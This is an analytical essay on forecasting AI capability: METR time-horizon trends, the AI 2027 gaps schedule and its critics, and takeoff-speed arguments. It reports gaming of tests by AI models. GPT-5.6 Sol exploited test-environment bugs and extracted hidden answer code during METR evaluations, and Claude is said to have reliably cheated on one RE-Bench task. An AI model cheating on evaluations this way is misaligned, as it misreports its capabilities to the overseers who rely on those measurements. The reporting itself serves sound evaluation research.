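Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 they projected that it would reach a working month of 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031. A later summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), gives 2027 to 2031.

Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

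| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

Growth seems to have sped up, but the size of the increase depends on where the trend line starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, the horizon's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. Poleg, whose dashboard uses METR's results file, gives 188 days for all models (about fourfold a year) and 129 days for those since 2023 (about sevenfold). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly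 tenfold growth a year. A shorter period is more relevant to current training methods, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual result can change the slope a lot.

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. After METR changed the tasks, its estimate for the same model rose to about three hours.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a projected date by less than six weeks.

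A shortage of hard tasks causes much more uncertainty. METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest.

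Month-long tasks would be expensive to add. If three people attempted each of 20 such tasks, METR would have to pay for about 10,000 hours of skilled work.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. In its summary of that model's tests, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scores the runs with cheating. The higher figure would mean that a model had already passed the one-month mark in June 2026, but METR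 doesn't consider either figure reliable.

METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

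### A date for a month-long task

Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table counts these doublings from the model's release in early February 2026. It also shows the dates if the model's true horizon was at either end of the confidence interval.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late April 2027 | Early January 2027 | Early June 2026 |
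| Four months | Early October 2027 | May 2027 | Mid-July 2026 |
| Seven months | Late December 2028 | Late April 2028 | Mid-November 2026 |

The dates in the last column have already passed, so the starting point matters about as much as the doubling time. METR could make the starting point less uncertain by testing with more long tasks.

AISI's projection of month-long tasks by 2030 also assumes that task length doubles every seven months. Its date is later than April 2028 mainly because models were less capable when AISI made the projection. Starting from GPT-5's original time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every seven months reaches 167 hours around March 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026 with about three times the horizon this trend predicted for that month, which makes the date almost a year earlier.

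Individual forecasts have moved in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 prediction of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. She had started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours, assumed slightly less than two doublings a year, and added a little in case progress was speeding up. By early March she considered the prediction much too conservative. AI Productivity reports that her new forecast was over 100 hours by the end of 2026, which would require a doubling about every three and a half months after Claude Opus 4.6.

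Cotra also said that the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at that length, partly because a month-long project usually consists of many smaller tasks, some of which can run in parallel. A team of agents might finish the project even if no single agent has a one-month horizon. Somebody still has to divide the project correctly, and a mistake in the division would affect every agent.

Growth could speed up further if AI helps to build better AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an internal capability index since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors then, and the index doesn't measure task length.

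These figures support a probability of about 70% that some model will have a 50% horizon of 167 hours on software tasks like METR's by the end of 2027. Most of the remaining 30% covers a return to slower growth. Reaching the same length at 80% success would take longer. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of roughly three to four hours in spring 2026, and doubling every four months from there would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

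### Ord's constant failure rate

Someone who depends on an agent's work needs a much higher success rate than 50%. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at any success rate. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If its 50% horizon is h, it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

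This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and that the 99% horizon is about 1.4% of it. METR's results allow a direct check of these ratios. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 are METR's first published values.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
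|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos | About 17 hours | About 3 hours | 18% |

All four models are well below 32%. They fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and succeed more often on very long ones.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, success depends on whether the model can do that kind of task at all, and chance errors along the way matter little. Mixing easy and hard tasks is enough to produce ratios like those in the table. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour on half of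 its tasks and 16 hours on the other half, and Ord's formula holds exactly within each half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 22%.

*Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum post, argues that Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 9% is weak evidence that the gap between the two horizons is growing, because a lower 50% horizon and a slightly higher 80% one would both fit comfortably within METR's margins of error. A reply points out that, oddly, the model's 50% horizon would have been lower if it had succeeded on some of the 15-second tasks it failed. Failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Claude Mythos's later ratio of 18% also suggests that the gap isn't steadily widening.

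Ord's model still captures the important point that demanding more reliability shortens the horizon drastically. But no one has good data on 99% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives Claude Mythos a 99% horizon of four minutes, which is almost exactly what a logistic curve through 17 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% implies. Ord's model gives 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the logistic curve gives seven seconds and Ord's model gives four minutes, so the 99% estimate depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster chooses.

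METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the horizons at other success rates. If Claude Mythos had a 99% horizon of four minutes in April 2026 and the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 167 hours in early 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it will get there in late 2032.

### From software tests to other work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear goals, automatic scoring and no colleagues to deal with. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that they rarely limit resources such as time or money and rarely penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters a great deal for multistep reasoning, because an agent that breaks its code in a test can try again, while one that emails the wrong price to a customer may not be able to take it back. Errors therefore compound less on METR's tasks than on work where mistakes are permanent, and METR's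 horizons probably overstate what agents can do on such work.

Witkin goes further and says we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small group of people drawn largely from its own circles. That is too harsh, because a biased group would make all the human times too long or too short, but it wouldn't make task lengths appear to grow from seconds to hours over seven years. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differ widely.

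Even in software, AI work that passes tests often isn't good enough to use. Project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

Marcus made similar objections in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after the Claude Mythos result caused alarm online. He points out that the chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether performance is reliable. He also credits much of the recent progress to conventional programs around the models, such as tools that run and check code. Whether the gain comes from the model or its tools matters a lot for extending the trend to fields where no program can check the work, though it hardly matters for a forecast of what agents can do.

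The best evidence about real work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve like METR's can convert these rates into rough horizons, if the two groups represent tasks of about three and six hours. The 50% horizon then rises from just under an hour to about two hours and 20 minutes, doubling every five months. At that pace it would reach 167 hours in spring 2029, about two years later than in a projection from METR's tests with four-month doubling. The 80% horizon barely changes, from 13 to 17 minutes. On this estimate, the agents became much better at long tasks they sometimes managed but only slightly more dependable on short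 ones.

That 80% estimate is shaky because it rests on only two groups of tasks. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gets similar numbers from the companies' more detailed data. He puts the 80% horizon at nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

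Some of that gap comes from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's testers are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at ten hours could therefore count as one hour at OpenAI. A factor of three or four remains, which the messiness of real work could explain. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

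At OpenAI, agents' success also varied widely by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A single horizon for "AI research" doesn't show these differences, and one for all office work would leave out even more.

Work that requires judgment is furthest from METR's original trend. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on checkable answers, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes months to become clear. A lawyer's strategy or a new line of research may need as many steps as a software project, but METR has only begun to collect the results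 needed to forecast when AI could do such work.

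## AI 2027's schedule for closing one capability gap after another

METR's trend predicts when AI will gain one ability, but replacing a programmer takes several. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI overtakes human programmers in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains that date by listing the gaps between doing well on a research benchmark and replacing an AI company's coders, then estimating how long each would take to close. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates.

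AI 2027's target was a "superhuman coder", an AI system that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run as 30 agents for every human research engineer. Each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

### Seven gaps

The schedule starts when AI masters RE-Bench, the AI research problems at the hard end of METR's original test. Lifland and Jurkovic defined mastery as an average score of 1.5, which they thought the best person could reach in eight hours per task. The median person scored 0.66 in that time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then, scored about 0.6 when only the best of its several attempts counted. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one because a model can succeed by luck and the other because Claude reliably cheated.

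Each gap after that adds another difficulty to all the earlier ones. The table gives median estimates of how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | What AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish coding projects of about a month at 80% success, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
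| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
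| Everything else | Close any gap the forecasters missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The model draws a length for each gap from a wide range, adds the lengths, and repeats this thousands of times. The ranges have long upper tails, so the totals tend to be longer than the sums of medians in the table. For example, Lifland's 80% range for the cost and speed gap runs from one month to 48, with a median of 6.9 months but a mean of about 22.

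The simulations gave a median date of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the model, the forecasters revised their medians to 2030, 2028 and 2033. All three are later than 2027, although Lifland and Jurkovic considered 2027 one of the most likely single years.

### Obstacles in turn and obstacles together

Suppose three obstacles take 12 months each. A developer needs 36 months to overcome them one after another, but only 12 if it works on all three at once. If the times are uncertain, and each obstacle independently has an even chance of taking more than 12 months, a developer working on all three at once has only a one-in-eight chance of finishing within a year.

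Lifland and Jurkovic added up their gaps, which assumes that developers would close them one after another. If developers instead worked on all seven from the start and each took its median time, the total time would be that of the longest gap, which is 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 18.3 for FutureSearch. The three forecasts differ by a factor of more than two when the gaps are added, but their longest gaps are nearly the same, so most of the disagreement comes from adding the gaps.

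AI can't reach the milestones out of order, because each one includes all the earlier ones. This is the argument for adding together the times needed to close each gap, but work on different gaps could still overlap. A student can study for both years of a course at once, even though passing a final exam on both requires mastering the first year.

The forecasters allowed for some of this overlap by shrinking the later gaps. Jurkovic put the whole feedback-loop gap at 12 to 24 months, then assumed that AI able to finish very long projects would already have closed about half of it. The numbers in the table are therefore the extra time needed after the previous milestone, so adding them is reasonable if the forecasters judged the overlap correctly. In that case, the longest-gap calculation is too optimistic because it uses gaps they had already shortened.

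AI's help with research shortens the time needed to close later gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms account for half of AI progress and more computing power for the other half, and that AI speeds up only the first. If AI makes work on algorithms 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end (Lifland's median for a superhuman coder), overall progress runs at 1.05 times the 2024 pace at the start and 4.75 times at the end. A gap that would take six months to close at the 2024 pace would then take 5.7 months if it came first and 1.3 months if it came last.

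A bug in their code overstated the speedups in between. Halfway through the gaps, the speedup for algorithms should have been 1.87 in this example, but the code gave 3.06. A six-month gap at that point would take three months instead of 4.2. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the bug brought the median date forward by about nine months.

### Which limits got a gap of their own

Long tasks are the only one of the most often forecast weaknesses with a row in the table. They account for over 40% of Lifland's total and almost half of Jurkovic's. The FutureSearch forecasters thought working without feedback was the most serious obstacle.

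The schedule has no separate row for hallucination. The 80% success rate partly covers it, since a project that relies on an invented function will fail. Tests can also expose the invented function in seconds. The feedback-loop gap concerns work without that safeguard, so it is the closest the schedule comes to covering hallucination. Lifland estimated that closing this gap would take six months.

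The schedule has no row for training data either. The FutureSearch forecasters raised data as a concern for large codebases, writing that if models needed synthetic examples of such complex work, generating them "could be a huge challenge". An AI company already owns the code its agents would work on. But the same forecasters pointed out that agents would have to cope with dozens of colleagues whose preferences keep changing and are hard to read, and no company has a record of those preferences.

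These omissions make sense for a forecast about coders at AI companies, but they mean the schedule can't be used to predict when hallucination or data shortages will end for anyone else.

### The evidence for the estimates

The forecasters had little evidence for their feedback-loop estimates. Half of Jurkovic's 12 to 24 months is 6 to 12, but his final median is 3 months. This is because he lowered the bottom of his range to half a month, in case training on checkable tasks carries over to other work, and the model uses the geometric mean of the range's two ends as the median. Lifland multiplied three rough ranges together, using OpenAI's o3-mini for the arithmetic. He admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work had been smaller than he expected.

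Lifland later found a mistake in his reasoning about cost and speed. Correcting it would have raised his estimate from 6.9 months to about nine using one set of data, or 22 using another.

Critics also doubted that the list of gaps was complete. One objection in the forum discussion *Comments on AI 2027* is that such forecasts have a poor record, because people discover more gaps once AI has closed the first ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the real goal. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* accepts the date for RE-Bench but argues that AI at that level might still be very far from a superhuman coder in production. The "everything else" row is meant to cover missing gaps, but it makes up only 13% of Lifland's total and 9% of Jurkovic's, which seems low for a technology that nobody has built.

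The best-known critic is titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, who examined the code in June 2025. One complaint was that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores. titotal also objected that nobody can validate guesses about the gaps facing a future technology.

titotal's main target was the assumed growth of AI's time horizon. Lifland gave 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

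4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around December 2028, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The curve matters most in a simpler forecast, which Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside this one and which only extends METR's trend. But it also helps set the length of the first gap.

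The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It defended the infinite time horizon by arguing that if AI were better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate would not fall below 80% at any length. To the objection about nanosecond horizons, it answered that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, which delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

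Both replies are reasonable, but they only support a curve that bends upwards at some point, not one that bends by 10% per doubling or has already started to bend. When Lifland tested the figure against his own intuition, he got about 7% per doubling for tasks between an hour and a month, and 30% between a week and four years. He still used a single figure, 8%, for the next model because he found no better curve that was as simple.

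The team also agreed that it had combined the parts of the gaps model badly, especially RE-Bench and the time horizon, and it paid titotal $500 for finding errors. Fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. An update in May 2025 had already moved his median in the gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030.

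titotal's broader advice was not to base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The team replied that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, even if they never write down a date, and "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is a good argument for building the model. It is a weaker argument for trusting the result, since a guess of "1.4 months" can look like a measurement.

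### What replaced the list of gaps

In December 2025 the team replaced its list of gaps with a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but needn't be 30 times as fast. It then separately models research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

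The gaps are now part of one number, the horizon that an automated coder needs. Lifland's estimates from April 2025 show how hard that number is to choose. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work. He raised this to ten years for tasks like METR's, partly because they lack difficulties such as poor feedback. His 80% range for the ten-year estimate ran from one month to 1,200 years.

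The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project breaks down a five-year difference, using Lifland's median estimates:

| Reason for the later date | Years added |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before it can fully replace coders | About 2 |
| New estimates, mostly of how fast the time horizon grows | About 1 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 |
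| Experiments also need computing power, which the old model left out | About 1 |

Corrections to the model changed the team's views more than anything that happened in AI that year, so the new date alone could have misled readers into thinking that AI had progressed more slowly than the team expected.

The new model still has no separate limit for data and treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible data shortage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI but took two seriously: models' difficulty learning on the job and their need for far more examples than people require. He thought AI might automate research without overcoming either, since a company could learn from all its deployed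 agents at once and update the model regularly.

### The 2026 revisions and the grading

In August 2026 the team added two more ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

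Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, with uplift minus 1 doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his doubling time and his threshold of 20 but changes the starting uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
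|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | His lower bound, from a METR study | Spring 2030 |

Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thinks its figure is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Better measurements of uplift would therefore improve the forecast a lot.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the team concedes that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems. He also thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would hold coding back, which is the nearest any of these forecasts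 comes to treating unreliable answers as the main obstacle. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

AI Futures Project also compares actual AI progress with the original scenario. In February 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on what it counted. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September.

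The team says its early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was roughly accurate. The next chapter was less accurate, because China hadn't merged its AI projects as predicted and the leading American companies hadn't reached the predicted level of security. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the team had chosen.

A grade of 75% is impressive for such a detailed scenario. Other forecasters also overestimated some results. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best 2025 score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the result was 81%. But the grade combines many measures, while the schedule has AI overcome obstacles one after another, so a single slow one would delay the rest. AI could progress at 75% of the predicted pace on most measures and still get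 stuck for years on work without feedback.

### *A Bear Case*

That is roughly what Thane Ruthenis (2025) predicted in *A Bear Case*, a forum post from about a month before AI 2027. He expected training by trial and error to make language models reliable at fixed tasks with checkable answers, but not at much else. He thought models mostly solve problems whose solutions resemble something in their training data, and lose track when a task grows too complex for those patterns. He didn't think any known method would fix this, but expected that someone would probably find a different approach in the 2030s. Until then, he thought, language models would be useful tools.

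Lifland estimated six months for a gap that Ruthenis thought current methods wouldn't close at all. Lifland's 80% range, from 0.8 to 45 months, leaves some room for a long delay. But the model gives every gap a finite length, so it can't directly represent an obstacle that needs a new invention.

Ruthenis, a sceptic, mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, but he allowed that it might take years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder tier, on which the best model then scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. If the harder tier counts, his main forecast was about nine months too early. He had also warned that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of his predictions might not hold. Astra's score doesn't show that AI has solved mathematics, but it makes his warning much harder to ignore.

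Ruthenis predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would continue the pattern. This looked plausible at first. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already out when he wrote. But by spring 2026, Claude Mythos had reached about three hours. Ruthenis had predicted some "meaningless benchmark jumps" and could describe these increases that way, but the description is harder to apply to the gains that OpenAI reported in 2026 on its own long research tasks.

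He also expected the evidence to have nearly ruled out rival views by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project did move its dates later that December, but mostly because it had corrected its own model, and in August 2026 it moved them slightly earlier.

His central claim, that gains would be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, has held up better. METR's November 2026 results support it, as they were much stronger on checkable tasks than on work that needs judgment. Even the most striking result in the AI Futures Project's August update fits the claim. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

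Ruthenis and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the third row of the gaps table, a month-long project with a vague description and no tests. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that no benchmark could yet show whether AI had reached their milestones. METR's new open-ended tasks are only a first step toward such a benchmark.

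## Whether the order of progress matters if takeoff is fast

In the *AI 2027* schedule, the last gaps close when AI can replace an AI company's programmers. Such a system could do AI research and perhaps start a fast takeoff, taking AI far beyond human ability within months. The order in which developers had overcome AI's limits might then seem irrelevant.

If thousands of AI systems can research hallucination around the clock, they might fix in a few months a weakness that would have taken people ten years. Hallucination, limited data and unreliable multistep reasoning would then be overcome at almost the same time. Money spent now on making models more truthful would buy only a few months' progress on a problem that was about to be solved anyway.

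But a fast takeoff could also make the order matter more, because people would have to rely on the tools they already had. Suppose a government has three weeks to decide whether a company may train its next model. Officials who already have an assistant they can trust to get facts right will probably decide better than officials who must first find and test one.

The two views are compatible because one is about what AI can do by the end of takeoff and the other is about what people can do during it. The second matters more if decisions made during takeoff are hard to reverse.

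### Forethought's three paths

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) makes the fullest case for caring about the order. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and describes three ways events could unfold before AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people).

| Path | What happens first | What to prepare |
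|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress | Automated safety research, perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI does larger and larger tasks in many industries, and many people lose their jobs | Ways to use huge amounts of automated work well, and plans in case governments can't keep up |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ambitious plans for coordination, and safeguards against assistants that mislead people |

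Which of these paths is most likely depends partly on which limits developers overcome first. If models stop hallucinating early, people have more reason to rely on them for information, which favours the third path. Reliability on long tasks and access to company records would favour the second. AI that is excellent at coding tasks whose results can be checked, but mediocre at everything else, looks most like the first.

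Forethought argues that early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools are available, and therefore which later plans can work. For example, a strict licensing law for AI developers might have no chance while most voters barely think about AI, but pass easily after AI has replaced a tenth of the workforce. On the silent path, a parliament much like today's would have to pass the same law.

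Some people would rather prepare only for AGI and ignore what comes before it, which Forethought describes as a bet on something close to the silent path. The bet could make sense if AGI arrives too quickly for other changes to spread, or if early work has unusual influence on that path because few other people are paying attention.

Forethought finds neither reason compelling, because today's systems already seem close to the kind that could change a great deal, and technologies rarely improve in one large jump. Notes to the newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, add that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. Some tools don't need many users. For example, journalists could consult automated forecasts and pass them on to the public, much as weather reports pass on satellite data.

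This is a good reply to the claim that nothing will change before AGI, though weekly chatbot use doesn't show that courts or ministries can change as fast. The reply about influence is weaker. Forethought finds the proposals for helping on the silent path underwhelming but admits this judgment is subjective.

Its other argument is that only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it, while later problems will have more people working on them, and perhaps vast amounts of AI labour. But this favours preparing for whichever change comes first, which on the silent path is the intelligence explosion itself.

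### Making a tool reliable six months sooner

Suppose a fact-checking tool will become reliable 36 months before takeoff if takeoff is slow, and three months before if it is fast. Extra funding could make the tool reliable six months sooner.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Months of use before takeoff, without the funding | 36 | 3 |
| With the funding | 42 | 9 |
| Increase | 6 months, or one-sixth | 6 months, or three times as long |
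| Increase if users need 4 months to adopt the tool | 6 months | 5 months |
| Increase if users need 12 months to adopt the tool | 6 months | None |

The absolute gain is the right measure if each month of use is worth about the same. A newspaper that catches 50 errors a month with the tool will catch 300 more in either case.

The proportional gain matters when the first months of use are worth much more than later ones. A parliamentary committee might use the tool to find out which of its usual experts make false claims about AI. It would learn most of this in the first few months, and a fourth year would add very little. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time used, six extra months are worth ln(9/3), or 1.10, in the fast case, where use rises from 3 months to 9, and ln(42/36), or 0.15, in the slow case, where it rises from 36 to 42. Even someone who gave the fast case a 20%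 chance would expect more benefit from it (0.22) than from the slow case (0.12).

Slow adoption can reverse this. If a court system needs a year to approve the tool, the funding achieves nothing before a fast takeoff. People preparing for the fast case should therefore favour tools that a small group can start using within weeks. Those preparing for the slow case have time to work on tools that need new laws or a lot of training.

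How long a tool is in use before takeoff depends on when the tool starts working and when takeoff begins, not just on how fast takeoff is. If takeoff lasts six months but starts in 2040, a tool that first works in 2027 can be used for 13 years beforehand. That period is shorter if AI progress speeds up before takeoff, or if the tool depends on the same advance that triggers takeoff.

### Davidson's estimate

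In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes his framework as an early formal model of takeoff. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that the framework, like the *AI 2027* schedule, assumes that AI helps more and more with research, so the last stages go fastest.

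Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year in that period, and thought it could grow a hundredfold. The increase would take 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold.

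He gave these probabilities, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | All cognitive work | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff is slower in the second column because Davidson expected AI companies to automate their own research before others automated the rest of the economy. Takeoff in research is therefore measured from an earlier point, when AI helps less.

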